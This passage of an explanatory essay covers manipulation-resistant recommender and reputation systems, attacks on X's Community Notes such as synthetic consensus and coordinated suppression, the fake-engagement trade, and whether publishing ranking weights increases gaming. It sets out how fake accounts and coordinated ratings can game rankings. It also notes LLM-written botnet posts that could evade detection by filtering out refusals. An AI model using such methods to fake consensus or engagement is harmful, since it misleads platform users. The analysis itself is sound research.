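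The bound follows because the mixed model gives any sequence of ratings at least 1 − *r* times the probability that the honest model gives it. The total divergence therefore can't exceed ln(1/(1 − *r*)), however long the sequence is, and the average falls as *n* grows. This holds even if the attackers work together and know every honest rating.

Suppose a system predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80 per cent of the time without manipulation, and a tenth of the accounts are fake. The bound guarantees at least 75 per cent accuracy on average once users have rated about 21 items. If half the accounts are fake, users must rate about 140 items for the same guarantee.

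However, an attacker usually cares about one product, and the bound covers only the average over many. If fakes made up a tenth of the data and distorted only one film's predicted rating, they could move it by up to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 without exceeding the bound.

Yan and Van Roy tested the theory on about 200,000 Netflix ratings of 500 films. They treated 4,000 users as honest and added enough fakes to make up 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the accounts. The fakes gave 250 films the top rating and rated the others much as real users did. One linear method and one that becomes linear as the data grows stayed below the theory's bound, while the nearest-neighbour method far exceeded it. The two robust methods were also no less accurate on honest data, and for users with long histories the nearest-neighbour method made the largest errors of the three. None of the three matched the accuracy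 of Netflix's own system. The fakes used a standard attack, so real attackers might be more effective.

### Making accounts earn their influence

Linear methods do not control the share of fake accounts. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an influence limiter, which instead gives every new account almost no influence until that account has proved useful. The limiter works separately for each target, meaning each user who receives recommendations.

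1. A new account starts with a credit of *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of fake accounts the platform wants to withstand and *c* is the total damage it will accept.
2. When the account rates an item, the platform works out how far that rating would normally move the target's prediction. It then makes only a fraction of the move. The fraction equals the account's credit, up to a maximum of 1.
3. The target tries the item and rates it, which shows how wrong each prediction was.
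4. The account gains credit if its rating improved the prediction and loses credit if it made the prediction worse.

A simple version moves the prediction from *a* to (1 − *β*)*a* + *βb*, where *b* is the prediction that would follow from full influence, and updates the credit *R* by

$$\beta=\min(1,R) \qquad\quad R_{\text{new}}=R+\beta\,\big[L(a)-L(b)\big]$$

*L* is the squared error, which lies between 0 and 1 if ratings do. Suppose an account has a credit of 0.001 and its rating would move a prediction from 0.5 to 0.9. The limiter moves the prediction only to 0.5004. If the target then likes the item (a rating of 1), the full move would have cut the error from 0.25 to 0.01, so the account's credit grows by 24 per cent, to 0.00124. If she dislikes it (a rating of 0), the full move would have raised the error from 0.25 to 0.81, so the credit falls to 0.00044.

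The damage bound follows from these rules. The error can rise by at most 1, so an account can lose at most *β* of credit on one item. Since *β* is never more than *R*, the credit can't fall below zero. With squared error, part of a move also does no more than a proportional part of the harm, so an account never does more harm than it loses in credit. An account that starts with 1/1,000 of a unit can therefore do at most 1/1,000 of a unit of net damage, and for 1,000 fake accounts the total is

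$$1{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=1$$

One unit is enough to make a single perfect prediction completely wrong, or to push 100 perfect predictions off by 0.1 each. That unit is the total over all items and any length of time.

The bound is on net damage, so an attacker can help a target first and do harm later. His accounts could rate a hundred films honestly and lie about the one he sells. Over the whole period, the target's predictions would be about as accurate as if the fake accounts had never existed, but the attacker would have made his sale. Resnick and Sami expect limited damage to leave attackers with no reason to attack. That is true only if a wrong prediction is worth no more to the attacker than the help he must give first. The bound also applies to each target separately, so the same 1,000 accounts could do up to one unit of damage to every user on the platform.

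### Why protection discards honest information

An honest newcomer starts with the same tiny credit as a fake, so the limiter discards most of the information in her first ratings. If each of her ratings were as useful as the one in the example, her credit would grow by 24 per cent each time and reach full influence after 33 ratings. If the platform prepared for a million fakes instead of a thousand, she would start with a thousandth as much credit but need only 65 ratings. The information that the limiter discards from each honest rater grows with log(*n*/*c*), so the platform can protect against many more fakes while losing relatively little extra information.

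Resnick and Sami proved that no other design can do fundamentally better. Any system that limits the damage from *n* fake accounts to *c* must, in the worst case, discard information in proportion to log(*n*/*c*) from every genuine rater. This is because fake accounts can earn a good record by luck. If 1,000 fake accounts guess at random whether a user will like each item, about one will be right ten times in a row. Among a million, about one will be right twenty times in a row. A platform that trusted any account with ten correct ratings would therefore trust lucky guessers too.

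A useful recommender can't withstand an unlimited number of fakes, because it would have to ignore honest raters entirely. *DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) works within this limit by restricting how many fakes can vote on any one item, while allowing an unlimited number over time. The system learns which accounts vote for items a particular user turns out to like. If accounts the user already trusts have given an item enough support, the system gives no new trust to the others who voted for it, so fakes can't gain trust by agreeing with a verdict that was already clear.

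The number of bad recommendations then grows only with the logarithm of the number of fake votes per item. Yu and colleagues tested the system on a year of data from Digg, a site where users voted for news stories. Stories averaged 1,239 honest voters. Even with 10 billion fake voters per story, only about 12 per cent of recommendations were bad, and the figure fell to about 4 per cent for someone who had used the system for a month before the attack. The result depends on a few very active honest voters, who together vote for most of the good stories, and on users staying long enough to build up trust.

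### Protecting a group without knowing its members

On many sites, a user rarely gets advice from the same stranger twice, so she can't learn on her own whom to trust. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) describes a protocol that pools what everyone learns. For every pair of participants, such as a buyer and a seller or a viewer and a film, the protocol keeps a probability, starting at 1, that it will let them interact.

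After each interaction, the users report how much they gained or lost. A learning algorithm then makes small adjustments, making interactions less likely between groups whose dealings go badly and more likely within groups whose dealings go well. If honest users were losing heavily to outsiders, separating the two would be a clear improvement. The algorithm does almost as well as the best such change, so large losses can't continue for long.

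Let *N* be the number of users, *T* the number of rounds and *ρ* the most that anyone can gain or lose in a round. For every group *H* that follows the protocol,

$$\text{payoff}(H)\;\ge\;\text{OPT}(H)-O\!\left(\rho\sqrt[3]{N\,T^{2}}\right)$$

OPT(*H*) is what the group would have earned if its members had known one another from the start and dealt only among themselves. The guarantee holds for all such groups at once, so it benefits even people with opposite tastes.

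Each additional dishonest user causes the honest users a total loss that grows with *k*^(2/3), where *k* is the number of rounds per user. Constants aside, the loss is 100 after 1,000 rounds and 10,000 after a million, so the loss per round falls from 10 per cent of *ρ* to 1 per cent. Christiano also proved that no protocol can reduce the total loss below the order of √*k*, which is about 32 and 1,000 for the same numbers of rounds.

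The protocol accepts or refuses an interaction that someone proposes, whereas a feed has to pick the best few posts out of thousands. Christiano says the model is a poor fit for a buyer choosing among hundreds of merchants with the same item. The protocol also requires honest users to report truthfully even when they could gain by lying. The average loss per honest user is inversely proportional to the honest share of accounts, so it is a hundred times as large when only one account in a hundred is honest as when all of them are.

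### What the guarantees take for granted

These learning systems assume that users eventually find out how good an item was. That assumption is reasonable for films, but less so for a health video whose advice takes years to prove right or wrong. It also fails when false ratings push an item down. If they keep a good restaurant out of a user's recommendations, she may never eat there, and the accounts responsible never lose credit. Resnick and Sami list this selection bias as an unsolved problem. They also leave open the problem of attacks in which a rating does little immediate harm but distorts how the system interprets later ones.

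An outcome that occurs frequently may still be a poor measure of quality. If a platform used clicks as the outcome, an influence limiter would give credit to accounts that predicted clicks well, including those that promoted misleading headlines. It would keep false engagement out of the score, but engagement would be no better a measure of quality. A guarantee about one quantity also doesn't protect others. The feed that De Toni and colleagues studied had a guarantee about unwanted videos, yet coordinated complaints could still fill it with repeats.

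Honest raters also need enough items in common with the target. Yu and colleagues estimate that only 0.1 to 1 per cent of honest users vote on a typical item. If a rater votes on 1 per cent of items at random and the target tries 1,000, they will have about ten in common. The rater gets credit only for the items she rated before the target did, perhaps five. At that pace, the target would have to try more than 6,000 items before she reached full influence in the earlier example.

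The other assumption is that accounts are hard to create in large numbers. If a platform sets its limiter for 1,000 fakes and an attacker creates 100,000, the possible damage rises from 1 unit to 100. Yu and colleagues explain why it is hard to restrict account creation. Asking for a passport or credit card drives away users who value their privacy, and fees undermine the free participation that makes these sites popular. Attackers can get past phone checks with cheap numbers, and they can repost CAPTCHAs on their own websites for visitors to solve.

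Yu and colleagues suggest a much lighter requirement, a one-minute computing task per account per week once votes on an item pass a high threshold. A week has about 10,000 minutes, so an attacker would need a million hijacked computers to keep 10 billion accounts voting. Ordinary users would hardly notice the task. But the protection depends on the logarithm in their bound, and far fewer fake accounts would defeat a system that only counted votes.

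### The trade in fake engagement

People were selling votes on Digg in 2007, according to Resnick and Sami, and by 2009 people could buy ready-made software for attacks with fake accounts. At the prices De Toni and colleagues cite for engagement from real people, 50 clicks cost between $0.40 and $1.50. In the news simulation, those clicks would bring an article about 135 genuine clicks.

Amazon sellers often buy reviews from real customers. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Reviewers bought the product, posted a favourable review and got their money back, so accepting reviews only from buyers doesn't stop the practice. Average ratings rose briefly, then fell after the sellers stopped buying reviews. The share of one-star reviews also went up, especially for new products, which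 suggests that most of these sellers had poor products. This supports Frankel and Kartik's suspicion that worse sellers game their ratings more.

Fake streams like those Deezer found can bring in large sums. In September 2024 US federal prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with using bots to stream hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. According to the indictment, Smith calculated in 2017 that 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day at half a cent per play, would earn about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year. Prosecutors alleged that he spread the plays over thousands of songs so that none would attract attention. An influence limiter wouldn't have prevented this, because it restricts how far an account can change other people's recommendations, and Smith's income depended only on the number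 of plays.

Language models have made it easier to write posts for fake accounts. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts and that replied to and reshared one another. The researchers found them because some had posted ChatGPT's standard refusals, which identify it as an AI. Software for recognising machine-written text couldn't reliably tell the accounts from human ones. This search would have missed any operator who filtered out the refusals, so the count gives little indication of how common such networks were.

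A model that can write a plausible post can probably also predict which films a person will like, so fake accounts could earn credit under an influence limiter with little human work. The limiter's bound would still hold, because each account would have to improve the target's predictions before it could do more than trivial harm. But an attacker could save the credit for the few items he profits from.

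## Ranking by agreement between people who usually disagree

An influence limiter gives an account weight only after its ratings have proved useful. Bridging instead ranks content by its support among people who usually disagree with one another, so a block of accounts that always votes the same way should gain little from its size.

The best-documented example is Community Notes, which Twitter started in 2021 as Birdwatch and X still runs. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. Meta has adopted the same algorithm, and TikTok and Google run similar systems.

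### Separating general support from shared opinions

Twitter first used a majority rule, under which a note appeared if at least 84 per cent of its raters found it helpful. Raters tended to approve notes from their own political side, so a large enough faction could publish what it liked. On 28 February 2022 Twitter switched to a model that predicts the rating user *u* will give note *n*:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

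A "Helpful" rating counts as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. The overall average is *μ*, the rater's leniency is *i*ᵤ, and the note's general support is *i*ₙ. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint *f*ᵤ by the note's viewpoint *f*ₙ, so it is positive when the two have the same sign.

The system infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings. Meta's *Community Notes* gives the example of three people who watch the same sports videos. Alex and Harshita rate the same five notes about football as helpful and Maria rates all five as not helpful, so Maria probably has a different view of football. The technique is collaborative filtering, which is also used to predict film ratings, but here the platform uses only the numbers estimated for each note. It typically publishes a note if the note's general support is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint is within 0.5 of zero.

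The table applies the model to two invented notes with 100 ratings each. The raters form two camps, with viewpoints of +0.5 and −0.5, which are half the scale apart. The overall average and every rater's leniency are both 0.17.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at +0.5 | 90, all "Helpful" | 50, of whom 40 "Helpful" |
| Raters at −0.5 | 10, all "Not Helpful" | 50, of whom 40 "Helpful" |
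| Share "Helpful" | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.90 | 0 |
| General support | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Majority rule | Published | Not published |
| Bridging | Not published | Published |

Viewpoint predicts every rating of note A, so the viewpoint term accounts for most of its support. Both camps like note B equally, so viewpoint can't explain its ratings, and *i*ₙ accounts for its support instead.

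If only one camp votes, the ratings alone can't show whether the note is good or merely partisan. The model leans towards treating it as partisan, because it penalises large values of general support five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. With the numbers above, unanimous votes from raters at +0.5 could not lift a note's general support past 0.29, however many of them voted.

### What happened after the switch

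Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the change. Raters became less sharply divided into two camps, even among contributors who were active in both periods, so newcomers don't fully explain the shift. But contributors became harsher, and the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32 to 39 per cent. Bertani and colleagues suggest this is partly because contributors must earn the right to write notes by rating in line with the eventual verdicts, and spotting a flaw takes less work than checking that a note's sources support it.

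Fewer notes received a verdict under the new rule. Ten outside evaluators judged 160 notes and rated those from after the switch higher on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. The study is observational, and Twitter and its users were also changing in other ways. It offers some evidence that bridging weakened factional voting, but little evidence on whether the notes improved.

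### Synthetic consensus

The system infers an account's viewpoint from its ratings, so whoever controls the account can choose its apparent viewpoint. A group of accounts can rate unrelated notes as if its members belonged to opposing camps, then all support the same note. The model counts this as agreement between people who usually disagree. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues call this synthetic consensus in *Gaming Consensus* (2026). Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X's parent company, xAI, and the others are at Stanford.

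The researchers ran every test offline, using X's public data up to January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. In one simulation, 100 accounts acquired viewpoints spread from −0.4 to 0.4. The researchers then calculated how many more ratings each recent note would need to pass the threshold. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

| Notes with general support below | Viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
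|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "Not Helpful" cut-off) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The figure of 10.7 per cent assumes that attackers could imitate the full range of viewpoints among real raters. It falls to 7.0 per cent with the range the simulated accounts actually reached. Notes that raters had clearly rejected were safe from the attack, and notes already close to the threshold were the most vulnerable. Some of these may have been good notes that had too few ratings, so the last row doesn't measure how much bad content an attacker could publish.

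Selvam and colleagues estimate that promoting one note costs about $30, nearly all of it for phone numbers to verify ten accounts. That estimate covers one month of phone service, but X also requires accounts to be six months old before they can rate notes.

They also found that a "Not Helpful" vote can sometimes raise a note's general support. Suppose 20 raters at −0.5 all find a note helpful. With the same assumptions as before, its general support is 0.24, because the model attributes most of the approval to the raters' shared viewpoint. Then a new rater at −1, further out on the same side, votes "Not Helpful". If the others had liked the note because it suited their side, he should have liked it even more. His vote is evidence against that explanation, so the model attributes more of the earlier approval to the note itself, and its general support rises to 0.28. If he had voted "Helpful",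 it would have risen only to 0.25. A "Not Helpful" vote can raise general support only when the existing raters are tightly clustered and the new one is more extreme in the same direction.

### Safeguards outside the equation

These results cover only the equation, not the other checks X uses alongside it. One looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes in the same way. Another recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. X also requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from each side, but accounts that have acquired opposing viewpoints meet this condition automatically. The first two checks should help most against an attacker who reuses accounts, and less against one who targets a single note.

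The calculation also stops when the note crosses the threshold, but on X a visible note attracts more ratings, and a bad one can fall back below the threshold. On the other hand, the researchers used a simple search for the best ratings to add, so a more careful attacker might need fewer ratings.

In response to the study, X added a check based on ratings that it requests from contributors. The check recalculates a note's score from those ratings alone and blocks the note if the result differs too much from the original score. An attacker can't choose which notes X will ask him to rate. If X asked a random 1 per cent of raters about each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts, which would raise the estimated cost to about $3,000. These figures are calculated rather than measured from the check's performance.

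X publishes its code and ratings, which made both the attack and the repair easier to work out.

### A minority can keep good notes hidden

A rule that requires agreement from both sides also lets either side block a note. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were truly helpful. Each data set had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with about as many ratings per note as on X.

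Some of the simulated raters coordinated against helpful notes with one political slant and rated everything else honestly. When they made up about 20 per cent of raters, no helpful note with that slant appeared, while notes with the opposite slant were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, the coordinated raters could hide nine in ten of the targeted notes with as little as 5 per cent of all raters.

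X tries to exclude unreliable raters by dropping those whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two thirds of the time. In a version of the simulation where bad raters voted down helpful notes of every slant, this filter worked until they made up about 12 per cent of raters. Beyond that, their votes changed the verdicts, so their ratings matched and the filter no longer caught them.

Five per cent of the 1.15 million raters in X's data would be nearly 58,000 accounts, which is a large group to coordinate. But the simulation scattered bad raters across notes at random, and a real group could concentrate on the few notes it cared about. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) tested this kind of targeted attack on a reconstruction of X's core model. One hostile vote per note from an established account was enough to remove 24 per cent of published notes, and five votes per note removed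 66 per cent. Five votes in favour of each waiting note could publish only 4 per cent of them. Published notes are fragile because many barely pass, and half scored below about 0.42 in the reconstruction.

X makes removal harder than this implies. In some cases a published note stays up until its score falls below 0.39, and X normally locks a note's status after two weeks. A sudden drop in published notes from one side could also reveal a campaign, although Truong and colleagues warn that the model's estimates of a note's slant become less accurate under attack.

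### Most notes never get a verdict

In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, 88.1 per cent of notes were still waiting for more ratings, while X was showing 7.9 per cent and had rejected 4.0 per cent. X may be right to withhold many of the waiting notes, but Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74 per cent of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it. In their simulations with only honest raters, the algorithm hid at least 30 per cent of helpful notes under realistic conditions. It hid only about 1 per cent when every rater rated every note, so a shortage of ratings probably causes much of the problem.

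The 0.40 threshold depends on the number of ratings as well as their content. Laprevotte shows that the penalty on general support has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings that show no support:

$$i_n=\bar r\times\frac{k}{k+9}$$

Here *k* is the number of real ratings, and *r̄* is their average after subtracting the effects of leniency and viewpoint. With the average leniency used above, a note that everyone in both camps likes needs 14 ratings to pass. Note B, with 80 per cent approval, needs about 60.

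Laprevotte found 178,783 waiting notes that would pass if they received enough further ratings like the ones they already had, but they may never receive them. Among the older notes, 44 per cent had received no more ratings from established raters after their first day.

Notes that do appear are often late. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) gives a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its visible note, whereas Bertani and colleagues report that a post on X gets half its reposts within about six hours. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 10 per cent of the widely shared false claims that ISD sampled received a visible note, and those notes took 46 hours on average to appear. The delay matters because visible notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45 to 62 per cent in studies that Laprevotte cites.

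Caution about showing notes may also drive away volunteers. Writers whose notes never appear are less likely to continue. The share of note writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63 per cent in early 2023 to 44 per cent in late 2024.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's proposed rule, from November 2026, compares each waiting note with notes that X has already published. It uses X's estimates of the raters but not X's score for the note. For each side of the political divide, it measures four things: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with strong viewpoints. A note qualifies if it meets four conditions.

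1. It does at least as well on all eight measures as each of five notes that X published earlier.
2. No note that X rejected did at least as well on all eight.
3. Its total support reaches a minimum, equal to about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still qualify after one more strongly negative rating from either side.

A supporting vote can never count against a note under this rule, whereas under X's formula a weak supporting vote can if it lowers the average.

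Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule would have published three quarters of the notes that X published and 35,945 that X did not. If X showed every note that passed either this rule or its own, the share of notes published would rise from 10.7 to 14.9 per cent. For notes that both rules published, the median time saved was only 0.9 hours, although the average was 9.3 hours because some notes had waited a very long time.

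Laprevotte judged quality using ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random. These contributors rated the added notes helpful 85.8 per cent of the time, slightly below the 90.8 per cent for all the notes X published but close to the 86.5 per cent for the notes that only X's rule had accepted. About a third of those published early no longer qualified once all their ratings were in.

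Using both rules would make notes harder to hide but easier to promote. To hide a note, an attacker would have to make it fail both rules, so one established account could hide 5.6 per cent of published notes instead of 24.4 per cent. To promote a note, the attacker would have to make it pass only one, so five accounts could publish 17.7 per cent of waiting notes instead of 4.0 per cent. Another safeguard lowers that to 11.9 per cent, but cuts the number of added notes by almost half and reduces the median gain in speed to ten minutes.

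Laprevotte proves that a new precedent can widen the range of notes that qualify but never narrow it. His test used a fixed set of precedents, but if X kept adding to the set, a manipulated note that got through could make it easier for later ones to pass.

### From notes to whole feeds

Harvard's Ash Center argues that bridging should be the default for whole feeds, because engagement ranking rewards division and chronological feeds reward whoever posts most. X took a small step toward this in June 2025, when it began asking some Community Notes contributors about posts that had received early likes. They could answer that a post made a meaningful point, was funny or didn't interest them, according to Engadget's *X tests... centrism*. Social Media Today reported that X told users their answers would not affect a post's reach, but might later help X "spotlight posts that are liked by people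 who normally disagree".

Bridging is harder to apply to a feed than to a set of notes. Raters judge a note for a specific purpose, whereas people on both sides may like a post because it is funny or because a misleading headline fooled them. Bridging can therefore reduce the reward for partisan anger without doing much about clickbait or padding. It also needs ratings from both sides, and most new posts get few reactions. A post for a small group with unusual tastes might never get enough ratings, even if everyone in the group valued it.

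Researchers have worked around the shortage of ratings by using software to predict which posts would bridge divides. Three of the five rankings in the trial by Stray and colleagues worked this way. The one closest to Community Notes replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable. By itself it had no statistically significant effect on hostility between the parties, and it reduced the time people spent on X. Another moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, also without a significant effect on hostility. When the researchers also moved down insults and outrage, hostility fell by 0.042 standard deviations. A ranking that added credible news did about as well, and the differences between the rankings were too small to establish that any was better than the rest.

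None of these rankings counted real votes from opposing groups, so the trial gives little evidence of how a feed version of Community Notes would perform. Like other experiments on a small share of users, it also couldn't measure how creators would respond. Stray and colleagues expect that journalists and politicians would become more constructive if a whole platform ranked posts this way. Some might, but a program that detects compassionate language is also a new proxy, and a writer can add sympathetic phrases to a post without making it fairer or more accurate.

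Some of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps, according to the project's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. If enough people choose feeds of this kind, creators will have a reason to adapt to them.

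## Whether publishing the ranking rules makes gaming worse

X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, along with the weights its main feed uses. Many platforms keep such details secret because they expect people to use them to game the rankings.

1. Publishing the rules lowers the gaming cost.
2. When gaming costs less, creators do more of it.
3. More gaming makes the ranking a worse guide to quality.

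The argument needs all three, and none of them holds in every case.

### Working out a secret rule

Creators can learn a lot about a ranking rule without reading it. Facebook kept secret the points it gave comments and reshares in 2018, but political parties in several countries noticed which posts now did best. Students in the ranking contests saw only past rankings and still tried to match what the formula rewarded, though they sometimes copied the wrong features.

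Testing a tactic takes many posts, because luck has a large effect on reach. Suppose luck typically multiplies or divides a post's reach by about 2.7 (a standard deviation of 1 in its natural logarithm), and a tactic raises reach by a fifth. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gain at the usual significance level, a creator needs about 470 posts with the tactic and 470 without it. Someone who posts once a day would need more than two and a half years to run this test, while an operator with 100 accounts that each post ten times a day could finish it in a day.

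X changed its weight on "not interested" four times in under four months, so a slow test would be out of date before it ended. Secrecy therefore does the most to hinder gaming by people with few accounts, while troll farms and marketing firms have the resources to find out the rules themselves.

Knowing the published weights isn't enough to game a ranking. A creator who learns that copying a link has a weight of 20 still has to make a post whose link people will copy.

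### What creators do with a published rule

The second premise is fairly strong for feeds. Gans and Kominers showed that when scores decide who gets a fixed number of places, making a proxy harder to game reduces average gaming. Making it easier to game should therefore increase gaming.

But publication can end some gaming by showing that it doesn't work. According to Mick, X's December code gives bookmarks a weight of zero, and none of the 31 scores uses hashtags. Creators who know this have no reason to ask for bookmarks or add extra hashtags.

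Honest creators need to know the rules too. The student in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model chooses to study because he knows how much the test and the homework count. If the teacher hid the weights and he guessed that the test counted for 80 per cent, he would cheat even under a grading scheme designed to make him study. Publishing the rules can also help users. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pointed out that people could learn from the heavy penalty for negative feedback in Twitter's 2023 formula that they could improve their feeds by using the "not interested" button.

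### When every creator knows the trick

The third premise doesn't account for who does the gaming. A score loses information when some creators game it more than others, and publishing the rules can narrow the difference between them. Suppose a trick adds 2 points to any item's score, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and good and bad creators are equally likely to use the trick.

| Creators who use the trick | Correlation of score with quality | Average quality of the top 1% |
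|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.7 |

If publishing the rules spreads the trick from a tenth of creators to half, the correlation falls but the top-ranked items get better. When only a tenth use the trick, they take about 96 per cent of the top places, so the platform fills those places from a small pool.

Publishing the rules rarely leads every creator to use the trick, as in the table's last row, because some refuse to use tricks and others never hear of them. When half the creators abstain, almost none of those who abstain reach the top 1 per cent. The table also leaves out any harm from the trick itself. If all creators pad their videos, the ranking is accurate again, but every viewer wastes time.

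*Clickbait vs. Quality* offers another objection to the third premise. In its model, making tricks easier can raise the quality of what people consume, because creators must add quality to get users to accept the tricks. This can fail if users can't judge an item before they consume it, if they differ widely in how many tricks they tolerate, or if the platform cares about users' benefit and not just about quality. It also fails when the gaming happens outside the item, as with bought likes, because users never encounter the trick and creators therefore have no reason to add quality. The model therefore gives little support for publishing details that help people write misleading headlines or run fake accounts.

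### Strategic classification in the dark

Secrecy can also make a platform's own decisions less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, which changes one part of the game between Jury and Contestant. Jury no longer publishes the rule, so Contestant estimates it from other people's results and adapts to that estimate. The paper defines the price of opacity as

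$$\text{price of opacity}=\text{error when the rule is hidden}-\text{error when the rule is public}$$

If this number is positive, Jury does better by publishing.

The earlier pass-mark example shows how that can happen. A public mark of 52 was perfectly accurate because everyone with an honest score of 50 or more knew to add any missing points by gaming.

Suppose Jury hides the passing mark. If people believe it is 50, those with honest scores between 50 and 52 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and Jury wrongly rejects them. If people believe it is 53, those with honest scores between 50 and 51 think they can't reach it, so they give up and fail too. Both mistakes shut out people who deserve to pass, without letting in anyone who doesn't.

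Secrecy works better if Jury has made no allowance for gaming. If the pass mark is 50 and public, people with honest scores of 48 or 49 can game their way in. If Jury hides it and everyone believes it is 52, those people see no point in trying, and the decisions are accurate. But this depends on people making that particular wrong guess, and if they guess 50, they game as much as before.

A platform that has built its rule to withstand gaming can therefore lose accuracy by hiding it. Ghalme and colleagues show that the price of opacity must be positive when enough people fall where a mistaken estimate of the rule changes the outcome. In their experiments with loan requests from the lending site Prosper, hiding the rule from applicants made the robust classifier designed by Hardt and colleagues less accurate.

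Feeds differ from this model because a creator who posts every day gets constant feedback and can correct a bad guess about the rules, while a loan applicant may get only one decision. Hiding the rules should therefore hurt newcomers most, since they have the least experience to learn from.

### Which weights X published

X's four main releases of code make a natural test of disclosure, but accounts of what they contained conflict.

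| Release | Engagement weights | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Published in a separate file | Withheld |
| January 2026 | Withheld | Withheld |
| May 2026 | Withheld | Small demonstration version |
| August 2026 | Published | Full version withheld |

The 2023 weights were easy to miss. According to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page that lists them, the main code contained placeholder zeros, and the real values were in documentation for a second repository. Twitter soon replaced the weights, but figures from both versions still circulate. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics reported a reply as worth 27 retweets, whereas the replacement list in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives 13.5.

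The word "weights" adds to the confusion because engineers use it both for the multipliers in a ranking formula and for the millions of numbers inside a trained model. *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* quotes Twitter's 2023 announcement that it would not release "training data or model weights". Twitter did withhold the trained model's weights, but it published the multipliers for likes and replies. Hello AI's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, a commentary on the May 2026 release, wrongly states that the 2023 multipliers were secret too.

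In January 2026 X withheld the multipliers "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The code named a constant for each action but didn't give its value. X's documentation for the May release also shows the formula without numbers, though the release included a small ranking model that people could run. Antipov reported that X added the working values on 13 August.

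The Keyword, a marketing publication, nevertheless attributed a full set of weights to the January code. Several of them, including 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the author answers, match the 2023 list. Other figures The Keyword gave would have badly misled its readers. It listed a bookmark as worth ten times as much as a like and a repost as worth twenty times as much, but in X's August values a repost is worth only twice as much as a like.

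X still held some things back in August. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, lists the instructions for the language model that screens posts, some filtering rules, the full trained model, and several cut-offs for how severe a violation must be, which X had replaced with 9.99.

### Plenty of advice and few measurements

Withholding the weights in January didn't stop people from selling advice on how to beat the ranking. One post that told users that X would reward conversation had more than 350,000 views. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that such tips couldn't possibly follow from the published code.

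VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) advised companies to have employees engage with an announcement in its first ten minutes "to artificially spike the velocity signal". PPC Land (2026) repeated the advice for marketers. But codepointer found no bonus for fast likes in the code X published, so if the tactic works, the strict time limit these articles described is not the reason.

Advice after the August release was based on better numbers. On the day X published the weights, Malk's *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* told creators that sharing a link was worth 40 likes and that most people were chasing the wrong signal. Social Media Today concluded that the best way to gain reach was to optimise for re-sharing. But Malk also warned that one report could destroy a post, mistaking a weight on a predicted probability for a fixed penalty.

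Language models have made published code much easier to use, so a platform can no longer assume that only specialists will understand what it publishes. Malk put the August release at more than 300,000 lines, too many for most creators to read. Mick reads each release with the help of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and posts a public summary.

This advice doesn't show what creators did, but X's later changes give a slight hint. By early December, its code had labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and referred to a check for "copy link bait". X may have added the check because creators started asking people to copy links after August. Or it may have acted before the problem grew. People were also trying to get replies and shares this way long before 2026, and Mick couldn't confirm that the labels were affecting the ranking yet.

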